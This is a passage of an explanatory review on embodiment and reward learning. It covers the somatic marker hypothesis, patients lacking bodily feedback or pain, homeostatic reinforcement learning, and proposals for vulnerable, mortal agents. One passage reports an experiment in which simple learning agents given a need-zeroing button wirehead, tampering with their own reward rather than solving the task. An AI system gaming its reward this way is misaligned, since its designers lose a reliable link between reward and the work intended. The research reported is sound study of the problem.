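The sweating before a choice is also hard to interpret. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues rearranged the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still came to prefer the good decks, but now sweated more before choosing from them, so the sweating may have reflected the size of the stakes. Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but if a strong reaction can mean either "good" or "bad", its strength doesn't show which way it pushed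 the player. In a study of 96 students by Crone and colleagues, only the most successful third sweated more before bad choices than good ones. The middle third learned the game without showing this difference.

Some researchers suggest that patients fail because they are slow to drop a deck that paid well at first. Bechara (2005), a member of the Iowa group, objected that this doesn't explain why patients who can describe the game correctly still play badly. That is a fair point, but Maia and McClelland found that healthy volunteers also reported accurate knowledge of the decks more reliably than they acted on it, possibly because they were still exploring. In 2005, Naccache and colleagues described a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe who failed at the game although his emotional reactions to pictures, including his bodily reactions, were normal. A lack of bodily reactions was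 probably not the cause of his poor choices.

About a fifth of normal adults also choose more from the bad decks than the good ones. Chiu and Lin think players respond mainly to how often they win. In the original game, the early losses on deck C cancel the $50 wins, so the player sees five wins and five draws instead of five wins and five losses. Chiu and Lin roughly doubled the payoffs so that these draws became visible losses, while keeping each deck's net result the same. They then had 48 students play the game twice. Although the students presumably had normal bodies and had 200 cards to learn from, they overlooked a rare, large loss and preferred B and D, the decks that won nine times out of ten. They showed no reliable preference for the decks that made money.

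### When the body stops reporting

If markers from the body guide choice, people whose brains work but who get less feedback from their bodies should choose badly. Pure autonomic failure comes close to testing this. *Pure Autonomic Failure* (Coon, 2023) describes it as a loss of neurons in the autonomic ganglia, clusters of nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord that help control functions such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. It usually begins in people's 40s or 50s. Patients can feel fear or excitement without the racing heart or damp palms that normally come with it.

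Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, gave such patients the gambling task and tests of recognising facial expressions, inferring what other people are thinking, and understanding social situations. The patients did as well as healthy people on all of these. They did worse only on a test of emotional attribution, which the researchers thought might depend more on subjective feelings. No particular emotion accounted for the difference, and the researchers said the finding needed further validation.

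Dunn and colleagues add that six patients took the gambling task and chose from the good decks significantly more often than the comparison group. A study this small could easily miss a deficit, but if losing autonomic reactions made people noticeably worse at the game, it would be strange for these patients to do better than the comparison group.

Damage high in the spinal cord disrupts both the brain's control of many bodily reactions and the sensations that return from the organs, as Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2005) explain in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) gave a card gambling task to people with complete injuries at the sixth vertebra of the neck, who had lost most feeling and movement below that level. The researchers expected these patients to take more risks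 than matched healthy people, but found no significant difference in which cards the two groups chose or how much money they ended up with.

North and O'Carroll left open a role for the body, because signals can still reach the brain through hormones and through the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut, heart and lungs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. They suggested that these pathways might matter at least as much as the spinal cord. Martin and colleagues found a little evidence for the vagus in 2004, when they tested people with implanted vagus nerve stimulators to control their epilepsy. When the stimulator was secretly switched on, the players began with the bad decks and moved to the good ones. With it off, they did the reverse. But over the whole game, they did no better with the stimulation than without it.

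The main opposing evidence comes from 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease that reduces nerve signals from the body. They did slightly worse than healthy people. Dunn and colleagues give this result little weight because the Iowa group had published it only in conference abstracts.

Supporters of the hypothesis can also appeal to the as-if loop. Someone who develops autonomic failure at 50 has had decades of bodily feedback, such as a racing heart or a churning stomach, and the brain may have learned to simulate it well enough to do without it. Heims and colleagues suggested this themselves. The idea is reasonable, but brain scans of 15 people with long-standing autonomic failure give some reason to doubt it. They showed less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, two regions that represent the state of the body and that the as-if loop should need. Less grey matter does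 not prove that a region has stopped working, but patients who had lost their autonomic reactions and some of the tissue for simulating them might have been expected to show at least a small deficit.

Dunn and colleagues' deeper complaint is that no realistic result could refute the hypothesis. If patients with autonomic failure play well, signals from their muscles may have helped them. If patients with spinal injuries play well, hormones may have helped them, and the as-if loop could explain either result. No one could cut off every signal from the body and disable the as-if loop without destroying much of the brain. The hypothesis would be more useful if it specified in advance when each loop matters. Bechara has proposed that the body loop works when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable, but Dunn and colleagues note that he hasn't explained why. His proposal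 also implies that patients with autonomic failure should have struggled with the card game, because its hidden losses make outcomes uncertain.

These patients' good performance is evidence that people don't need normal autonomic feedback at the moment of choice, at least when betting toy money. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the patients had learned what money was worth decades before they fell ill. But during the game, after the disease had taken away the bodily reactions that were supposed to teach them, they still learned which decks lost money. They continued to receive a measured result after every card.

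### Born without pain

People who lose bodily feedback through illness later in life may still have needed it to form their values in the first place. People with congenital insensitivity to pain never had one important part of that feedback. They have never felt a burn or a broken bone as painful, so an as-if loop has no past pain to replay.

*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) follows up five adults aged 23 to 57 with one form of congenital insensitivity to pain. All five had normal intelligence and a normal range of emotions, and all had lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor injuries became infected. Three had bitten off the tip of the tongue in childhood, and three had broken arms or legs. One had lost a leg below the knee to an infection, and two had no useful vision in one eye.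 The inability to feel pain does not explain all of this damage, because the same mutation reduces tears, which leaves the eyes unprotected, and seems to make people unusually prone to infection. Four of the five came from one extended family, so they may resemble one another more than other patients would.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes a British girl who, at six months, bit her fingers while teething and injured them without any distress. When she was four, she broke a bone in her foot. Because she did not complain of pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and took weeks to find the fracture. By the age of five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She could learn from words a rule that most babies learn by hurting themselves, but she could not have used reasoning alone to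 detect that she had just broken a bone.

Pain helps people learn which things do damage, and it signals damage when it happens. People can learn much of the former from instruction instead, though slowly, and a baby can't. Detecting damage as it happens requires some kind of reading from the body at the time. An adult who knows that scalding food is dangerous can still burn her mouth if she can't feel that a mouthful is too hot, a problem that Zhang and colleagues report. As a substitute for pain, they recommend inspecting the hands, feet and joints daily, but pain works all day, while an inspection happens once and only if somebody remembers it. Many of these injuries therefore do not show that the patients value the wrong things. The patients may know what is bad for them but lack the signal that it is happening, like the can-collecting robot with a broken battery gauge.

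Researchers can study the values themselves by asking people about someone else's pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger and colleagues tested people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words matched those of healthy people, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt without any visible or audible reaction, their pain ratings were significantly lower and more variable than those of healthy people, and they found the clips less upsetting.

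The patients' judgement stayed reliable when they had another person's description or grimace to go on. It became less reliable when they had to work out from the event itself how much it would hurt, whereas a healthy viewer might be able to draw on a similar injury. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. The healthy group showed no such relationship, perhaps because they could rely on their own experience of pain. Personal experience seems to affect ratings even in people who feel pain normally. In *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation* (2025), volunteers who received painful shocks then gave higher empathy ratings to pictures of painful scenes, but not to other pictures.

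Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron followed this up in 2009 by scanning the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they looked at others in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that two regions that commonly respond to pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, responded in both groups. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions near the midline of the brain that help with taking another person's perspective. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, the researchers thought the patients might be using these regions to make up for being unable to simulate how the pain would feel.

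The similar responses in the insula and cingulate are easy to overinterpret. In a study covered in Radiology Business' *The ‘pain matrix’ may only be peripherally related to pain*, Salomons and colleagues applied a painful stimulus to the hands of four ordinary volunteers and two people who cannot feel pain. The volunteers rated the pain 3.2 out of 10 on average. The other two felt none, but the brain regions that usually respond to pain were just as active in them. Activity in these regions may have more to do with noticing something important than with suffering. The behavioural results from 2006 are therefore better evidence than the scans of what the patients could judge.

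People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack only one kind of bodily feedback. They still feel hunger, tiredness, itch and emotional pain, so they have many bad experiences from which to generalise. An agent with no bodily feedback would have to rely on human records for all of this, and we can't learn from human patients how well that would work.

### Rewards made by goals

Many things people work for do nothing for the body. A crossword solver is pleased when the last word fits, even though it makes them no better fed or safer. The gambling task is a modest example. Dunn and colleagues report that players show a similar pattern whether they play for real or toy money, so people can learn which decks to avoid when they win or lose only fake banknotes or a number on a screen.

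McDougle and colleagues (2022) found that arbitrary outcomes could become rewarding for people because they met a goal. Suppose an experimenter asks you to collect blue spirals and avoid red ones, and you have to discover which of two buttons produces which. In the temporal-difference rule, a blue spiral would count as r = 1 and a red one as r = 0, and the value of the button that produces blue spirals would rise just as the value of the mouse's tone did. If the experimenter now tells you to collect red spirals instead, a red spiral counts as 1 and a blue one as 0. The new instruction changes which outcome is rewarding, as a sodium shortage did for the rats at the salt lever, but without any change in your body.

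This makes it hard to maintain that every reward a person learns from must come from a bodily need. But it doesn't show that people could have acquired such flexible rewards without a body. Volunteers in an experiment have been rewarded throughout their lives for finishing what they start, for example with praise from their parents or with dinner. Carrying out a stranger's instructions may feel worthwhile only because of that history.

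de Font-Reaulx distinguishes three views of what plays the part of reward in people. They have different implications for an agent that has no body.

Nativists hold that reward consists of innate signals from a fixed list of things, such as rich food, sex and injury. Everything else gets its value by predicting something on the list, as a $20 bill does. This fits the temporal-difference rule well, since the rule needs a simple and stable number to learn from. If nativists are right, designing an agent with human-like values would start with a body or a good imitation of one. The main objection is that the view seems to get people's motives wrong. It implies that someone who does science or loves their children is really working for future signals from food, sex and safety. And if the signal is all that matters, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. People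 do sometimes behave like this, as when they can't stop scrolling through bad news, but they regard it as a problem and can sometimes resist it on reflection.

A nativist could reply that evolution selects for neither science nor happiness, and that people may be wrong about their own motives. That would explain why their motives look unflattering, but not so easily why, on reflection, they object to getting the signal by an easier route. A person who wanted only the signal would have no clear reason to object.

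On the goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx associates with Juechems and Summerfield (2019), reward is the achievement of something a person wants for its own sake, including goals acquired during life. Examples include proving Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, or seeing one's children flourish. The view fits the results with arbitrary outcomes well, and it suggests that an artificial agent with a goal already has what it needs for reward. De Font-Reaulx's main objection is a regress. People presumably learn new goals, and to do so they need some standard for telling better goals from worse ones. If that standard is another goal, its origin must be explained too. If the chain ends with goals that people are born with, the view becomes a version of nativism with a longer list of innate rewards. He adds that a proof and a mouthful of sugar seem to affect learning in very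 different ways, which is odd if both are rewards.

An experimenter who assigns volunteers a goal, such as collecting blue spirals, avoids the regress during the experiment, because the volunteers don't have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to decide that, including when an engineer gives an agent a goal. The agent may learn very effectively how to reach the goal, but its success is no evidence that the goal was a good one.

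De Font-Reaulx's own proposal is that reward signals are evidence about what is good for an agent. He distinguishes these signals from what the person is ultimately after, which he calls basic value. In the mathematical version, an unknown quantity θ (theta) determines how good each outcome really is. The agent has beliefs about θ, updates them when it gets evidence, and rates each option by its average value under those beliefs.

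He gives the example of a doughnut that someone wants until she reads that it contains 600 calories. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose she starts with even odds that the doughnut is good for her overall (+1) or bad for her (−1), so its expected value is 0. The first bite is delicious. She thinks a doughnut is twice as likely to taste this delicious if it is good for her overall, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the expected value rises to 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. Then she reads the label. She thinks a calorie count this high is three times as likely if the doughnut is bad for her, so the odds fall to 2 to 3 and the expected value to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. She now wants it less than she did before the first bite, although there has been no time for any feedback from her stomach.

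The most important difference from nativism is that this calculation treats tastes and sentences in the same way. Bodily signals are one source of evidence about value, and a label, a warning or a parent's explanation can be another. The proposal also handles the button that produces pleasure. If the button makes that signal equally likely whether or not anything good has happened, someone who understands this should not change her odds. De Font-Reaulx compares the signal to an optical illusion, which people can learn to discount. The proposal also fits the case of the girl who stopped biting her fingers, since adults changed her behaviour by giving her reasons when she had no bodily signal to stop.

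The calculation depends on knowing how likely each piece of evidence would be if the doughnut were good and if it were bad. Someone who had wrongly learned that high calorie counts indicate healthy food would want the doughnut more after reading the same label. Feedback from the body or the world may keep these background beliefs accurate. The proposal allows for this but doesn't settle how much of that checking each agent has to do for itself.

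The main objection is that it is hard to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx replies that it is whatever quantity a mind uses to regulate its motivation, and that it need not correspond to anything real. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does, and predict how new evidence will change his behaviour, whether or not anything is holy. This account explains Kurt's psychology, but it gives us no way to check whether his values are right in a new situation. That would need a standard outside Kurt's mind, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether there is one.

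## Software agents with simulated bodily needs

Bodily needs are easier to check than Kurt's valuing of holiness, which nobody could verify from outside. An animal's salt level is either close to the level at which its cells work properly or it isn't. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this standard into a reward for a learning program. Most reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, but Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the agent's internal state, so the same mouthful can be good for the agent at one moment and bad for it at another.

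### Reward as a fall in drive

In their model the state of the body is a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …), with perhaps one number for water and one for salt. The set points form a matching list, H*. The drive D(H) measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, so that a big shortage counts for much more than a small one. When the agent consumes something that changes its state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

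r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4, m = 2 and a set point of 10 for both water and salt, an agent at (10, 10) has a drive of 0. Two units of salt take it to (10, 12), where the drive is √(2⁴) = 4, so the reward is 0 − 4 = −4. An agent at (10, 6) has a drive of √(4⁴) = 16. The same two units lower its drive to 4, so the reward is 16 − 4 = +12.

| Water and salt before | Salt consumed | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
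|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 10, 6 | 2 | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| 10, 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 10, 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 6 | 2 | 22.6 | 16.5 | +6.1 |

The second helping of salt is worth less than the first, and a helping of eight units overshoots so far that it is worth nothing. In the last row, the agent is also thirsty, which roughly halves the value of the salt. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

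### What the agent has to know

The reward for two units of salt goes from −4 to +12 without any relearning, much as the salt lever became attractive to rats that were suddenly short of sodium. But the agent can use this only if it senses H, its current salt level of 6, and can predict K, the rise of 2 from what it is about to swallow.

A stored average would not change sign with the agent's state. An agent that had only ever eaten salt at (10, 10) would store its value as −4 and avoid it during a shortage. An agent that had eaten salt equally often in both states would store its value as (−4 + 12)/2 = +4 and eat it even when it already had plenty.

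The formula gives the reward in a new bodily state, but whether an agent with a reading of H acts on it depends on how the agent learns. In the simplest version of the model, the agent learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each internal state. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that this agent must experience a state before it can learn what an action is worth there, so it would fail the salt-lever test. They also describe a model-based version, which would pass because it predicts outcomes. It would even do better than real rats, valuing sugar water properly as soon as it became thirsty, provided it knew that sugar water relieves thirst.

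Even the simplest agent with a simulated bodily need can avoid some dangers it has never encountered. In one simulation, an agent with a single internal variable started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Long runs in one direction are rare at first, and each time the agent drifts outwards and comes back, it learns that those outward steps are bad. This depends on the steps being small, so it would not protect an agent that could poison itself with one mouthful.

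K also has to come from somewhere. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate it from taste and smell. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) give simulated rats an innate first estimate for the taste of sodium and let experience correct it:

new estimate = old estimate + ε × (actual effect − old estimate)

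Here ε is a learning rate. Real rats that are short of sodium cannot at first tell sodium chloride from lithium chloride, and they drink both eagerly. The simulated rats do the same, because the two salts taste alike and start with the same estimate. Lithium does not replace the missing sodium. The simulated rats sense their shortage correctly and have the right set point, but they choose badly because their prediction of K is wrong.

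A tasty food can distort the reward more directly. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus for tastiness to the fall in drive. In the salt example, a bonus of 4 for every two-unit helping would cancel the reward of −4 for eating at the set point. The agent would still regulate its salt, but as if its set point were 11.

### Why the agent has to be impatient

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its drive as low as possible over time, as long as it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward one step away by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on until the agent reaches its set points, where the drive is 0. The total discounted reward is:

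(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can get more reward only by shrinking the last bracket, the total discounted drive. The path with the most reward is therefore the one with the least deviation from the set points.

Suppose two agents start at (10, 6) and γ = 0.9. The careful one eats two units of salt and then two more, so its drive falls from 16 to 4 to 0. Its rewards are 12 and 4, for a discounted total of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. The careless one first lets its salt fall to 4 and then eats six units, so its drive rises from 16 to 36 before falling to 0. Its rewards are −20 and 36, for a discounted total of −20 + 0.9 × 36 = 12.4, which is lower than the careful agent's.

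If γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever the path. Both agents earn 16, although the careless one might have died on the way. Even at γ = 0.99, a common choice in practice, the careful agent would earn only 0.32 more. The theorem is correct about which behaviour is best, but a learning algorithm may not find that behaviour when so little reward depends on it. The theorem also holds only if the agent's estimates of K are right on average.

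The agent adds up future changes in drive, so it can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a 1980 experiment in which rats received alcohol after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered the rats' body temperature sharply on the first day but hardly at all by the eighth. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in response to the signal. This is hard to explain with a rule that adjusts stored values by the animal's present need, like the formula with κ, because the rats were not cold when the signal came. The homeostatic agent learns the same response but needs several rounds of feedback.

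### A network that sets its own learning rate

In these models, a shortage changes what the agent is rewarded for, but not how well it can learn. A shortage could affect both in a program that Damasio, the neurologist behind the somatic marker hypothesis, helped to build. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes how this small network was trained to recognise handwritten digits and, separately, pictures of clothes. Its "body" was its learning rate, which determines how much each example changes the network. If the rate is too low, the network cannot keep up with change, and if it is too high, learning becomes erratic.

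The digits acted on the network a little like food and drugs. Digits from 5 to 9 raised its learning rate, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. Every hundred images or so, the network went through these steps:

1. It classified the current image, say as an 8.
2. It worked out what an 8 would do to its learning rate.
3. It tested two copies of itself on the images it had seen most recently, one with the changed rate and one with the present rate.
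4. If the copy with the changed rate was more accurate, it "ingested" the 8 and adopted the new rate. Otherwise it rejected the 8.

Man and colleagues also swapped labels repeatedly during training. One swap could relabel every 0 as "nine" and every 9 as "zero", which also reversed how those images affected the learning rate. They tested from 0 to 500 swaps per pass through the data, and compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose learning rate drifted randomly. They ran each version 20 times.

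When the labels were stable, the network with the constant rate was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was slightly worse. The gap stayed small up to about 10 label swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. In another test, where the pace of change rose and fell, the self-regulating network had the best average accuracy. It raised its rate quickly when change sped up but was slow to lower it when change slowed.

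This is an advantage under changing conditions, but it is not clear that need or vulnerability produced it. A network has to learn quickly when the labels keep changing, so a constant learning rate higher than the one in the experiment might also have done well. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with ADAM, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. The most useful control would have been a network that tested copies of itself with slightly higher and lower rates, without any digits to ingest. It would have had no needs and would never have had to wait for the right digit.

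Man and colleagues argue that their design differs from earlier "homeostatic" networks, which kept an arbitrary number within a range. They say the learning rate matters to the network itself, because a bad rate leads to worse classifications, which can lead to more bad decisions about the rate. The argument is good, but the paper's pseudocode does not fully implement it. The label that the network assigns determines which way the rate moves, regardless of the true label. A poisonous mushroom harms a person who mistakes it for an edible one, but a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets the effect of an 8, as it predicted.

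### Simulated pain and simulated needs

The clearest advantage of agents with simulated needs is in meeting those needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports Yoshida's finding that agents with a simple reward for capturing food did not learn to regulate themselves. This is unsurprising, since such a reward gives an agent no reason to stop eating. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several rewards based on internal state in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* and found that rewarding a fall in drive worked best.

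The design of the learner matters as well as the reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compared two kinds of agent with the same simulated needs. One used a single learner for all the needs, and the other had a separate module for each. The modular agents reached their set points faster and stayed closer to them after conditions changed.

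It is harder to show that an internal signal helps an agent do something else in a new situation. Petrowski and Gašić (2026) tested this with simulated pain in *Exploration Through Introspection*. Their agent moved around a 49-square grid and earned a point for every step it spent on the square with food. In the harder version, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Some agents also estimated the probability that they were in "pain" and subtracted a multiple of that probability from their reward. These agents had no body, so they inferred pain from whether their reward was negative. A "normal" version of pain was meant to resemble healthy perception, and a "chronic" version a disorder.

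The table gives the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that each kind of agent spent on the food when the food moved. Each figure comes from 300 runs with the best settings that Petrowski and Gašić found for that kind of agent.

| Basic reward | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| food only | 1,586.5 | 3,101.8 | 4,142.5 |
| food compared with a fixed target | 4,171.1 | 4,173.1 | 4,178.1 |

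Pain makes an enormous difference in the first row and almost none in the second. This may be because, under the chronic pain settings, an agent gets a bad reading 60% of the time whether or not it is in pain. The readings carry no information about whether it is in pain, so the estimated probability of pain stays at about 0.78. Normal pain is also nearly constant in the first row. The reward for food is never negative, so every reading is harmless and the estimate soon settles at about 0.05.

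The "pain" in the first row is therefore little more than a fixed penalty at every step. This can still help an agent that gives untried actions a value of 0, as is common. Any action that is penalised and finds no food soon has a lower value than an untried one, so the agent explores. In the second row, the basic reward already subtracts a fixed target at every step, and adding another penalty changes little. Petrowski and Gašić compare chronic pain to a constant deduction. Their experiment shows that a penalty at every step can make a simple learner explore, but it provides little evidence about the value of sensing a body.

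*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a more careful comparison, with predictions registered in advance. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The agent received a reward equal to the fall in drive, plus a reward for reaching the goal.

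All 20 training runs with slowly growing needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone. Metoyer then tested needs that never grew back, so agents were rewarded only once for picking up the key and once for opening the door. These agents first solved the task after a median of 283,424 steps, compared with 311,832 for agents whose needs did grow back, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agents had benefited from the rewards for these two actions, which a designer could have supplied without any needs.

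Metoyer also tested agents on layouts they had not trained on. At least in this task, agents whose only need was to see new views generalised worse than agents with an ordinary novelty bonus, a reward that shrinks each time the agent sees the same view and involves no internal need. On new layouts of the same size, the agents with the bonus had an average success rate of 0.70 over the course of training, against 0.39 for those with a slowly growing need and 0.06 for those with a faster-growing one. On a grid twice as wide and twice as high, the figures were 0.58, 0.33 and 0.01.

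In another test, the agents could press a button that set all their needs to zero, much as a drug might remove hunger without providing food. Researchers call this kind of interference with one's own reward wireheading. The agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, adding the button reduced the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to 0.

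The failure is surprising because the agents could have earned more of their own reward by solving the task than by ignoring it. The cancellation that makes the theorem fail at γ = 1 also limits the total reward from relief to 0.75, the drive the agents started with, however often they pressed the button. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent that solved the task and used the button once or twice could have earned at least 1.46. The learning algorithm did not find this strategy. The agents kept their needs low and otherwise behaved almost at random, often picking up the key but seldom opening the door. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each press, the agents learned the task again in all 20 runs.

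Some researchers have hoped that rewards with an upper limit would be safer, since an agent can gain only so much by exploiting them. Metoyer's result shows that a learner can still get stuck when its reward is limited, but it covers only one learning algorithm and two small puzzles, and Metoyer makes no claim about animals. The agents learned well when they had no easy way to satisfy their needs.

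### A body made of numbers

The bodies in these experiments are all variables in a program, so the results support making rewards depend on an internal state but don't show that an agent needs a physical body. In the formula r = D(H) − D(H + K), H doesn't have to be water or salt. In a review of the field, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) mention a proposal that people's financial goals work as set points in the same way. If a savings target can be a set point, the mathematics applies to targets in general, not only bodily ones.

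Many researchers in this area would accept this point but deny that it is an objection. In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) define internal states by what they do. These states change according to their own rules, stay fairly stable while the outside world varies, and provide the agent's basic rewards. Lee and colleagues trace this idea to the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, who defined survival as keeping certain essential variables within bounds and deliberately left out what the system was made of. On this view, a simulated salt level counts as an internal state for a simulated agent.

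Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, agrees that the physical origin of a signal doesn't matter, but says the signal has to affect what the agent does. A battery reading that the agent merely records does not count as interoception. This can be tested by checking whether the agent tracks its own condition accurately, keeps it within bounds when something disturbs it, learns or explores differently when uncertain, and changes its immediate goals when its condition gets worse.

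Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting a penalty for poor internal condition from the task reward may ensure that success at the task cannot make up for serious internal damage. Subtraction alone does not ensure this. If an agent loses 5 points by seriously damaging itself and gains 6 by finishing the task, it still gains 1 point overall. The designer would have to make the penalty larger than any reward the task could give.

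Defining internal states by their function is a good answer to the objection that simulated needs are fake by definition. But it also means giving up the idea that the body must be physical, and it leaves open whether an agent needs more than a reward that depends on its state. The agent might also need a vulnerable body, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines as one whose condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. The agent in the salt example is not vulnerable in this sense, since it can move and choose just as well with 6 units of salt as with 10. Metoyer's agents are not vulnerable either, because they lose reward when their needs grow but keep all their abilities.

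A physical body might still provide something that a simulated one lacks: consequences that nobody thought to program. Someone has to specify how salt affects a simulated agent, whereas a walking robot's motors heat up whether or not its designers thought about heat. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, give a four-legged robot's controller the temperatures of its motors and tie part of its reward to thermal limits. The designers still had to decide to measure the heat, set a limit and turn it into a reward. Without temperature sensors, the robot would still overheat but would learn little about why.

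A controller might learn the same thing from a good simulation of the motors. To test this, engineers could train one controller on temperatures from a real robot and another on simulated temperatures, then give both robots a load they had never carried. If the first controller performed better, the engineers could add the missing physical effects to the simulation and repeat the experiment. If the advantage then disappeared, it would have come from better information about the motors, which a program can also supply.

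## The proposal to build vulnerable and mortal agents

Better thermometers would not satisfy Christov-Moore and colleagues, whose group includes Antonio Damasio. They think an agent needs something to lose. They have in mind robots that care for old people, work in disaster zones or go on space missions, where nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. An agent that could suffer damage and die, they argue, would cope better with surprises and would have a reason to look after those around it. The argument has five steps:

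1. The agent is part of its environment. Its sensors, its motors and whatever chooses its actions are things in the world, so events in the world can damage them.
2. The agent can enter states that it cannot leave. Taking the lid off a jar is easy to undo, smashing the jar is not, and death is the extreme case.
3. To stay out of such states for a long time in an unpredictable world, the agent has to keep its options open.
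4. To keep its options open, it has to learn what causes what, and this knowledge carries over to new circumstances better than habits suited to one task.
5. Other agents can add to its options or take them away, so their options become worth protecting.

A robot is clearly part of its environment, and some damage is clearly permanent. Both conditions are easy to simulate. A simulated robot's camera can blur with wear, and its joints can weaken when it runs short of energy. Its death has to be final, however, whereas in most reinforcement learning a character that falls off a cliff reappears at the start, and the learner keeps whatever it learned from the fall.

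A physical body does not make a machine mortal in this sense. If the owner copies a robot's memory every night and keeps a spare body, the robot loses at most a day of memories in a fatal fall. Animals cannot be restored this way, but whether a robot is mortal would depend on how it was designed.

### Keeping options open, in bits

The argument measures an agent's options by its empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define this as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings. (Polani is also one of Christov-Moore's co-authors.) In symbols:

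empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is what the sensors register afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The maximum covers every way the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, even if it never does it. When every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of results that the agent can reach and tell apart.

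Suppose a robot stands between two rooms and has two actions, "left" and "right".

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each action leads to a different room | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Each action leads to the wrong room one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Chance alone decides which room it enters | 0 bits |
| The wheels have jammed | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| The rooms look identical to its sensors | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

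A destroyed robot also has 0 bits of empowerment, since nothing it does makes a difference. An agent that seeks out states with high empowerment will therefore avoid destruction, even though nobody rewards it for surviving. But a robot with 0 bits is not always destroyed, as the robot with jammed wheels may only need repair. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because a robot on a crumbling ledge may have as many possible moves in the next second as a robot in a field.

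A more serious difficulty is that empowerment does not depend on what the options are for. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, point out that a dimmer dial is more empowering than a light switch because it gives control over more levels of brightness. (If each turn of the dial set the brightness at random, the switch would be more empowering.) By this measure, a dial with eight settings gives 3 bits of empowerment, while a valve that turns a patient's oxygen on or off gives 1. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves it with few options.

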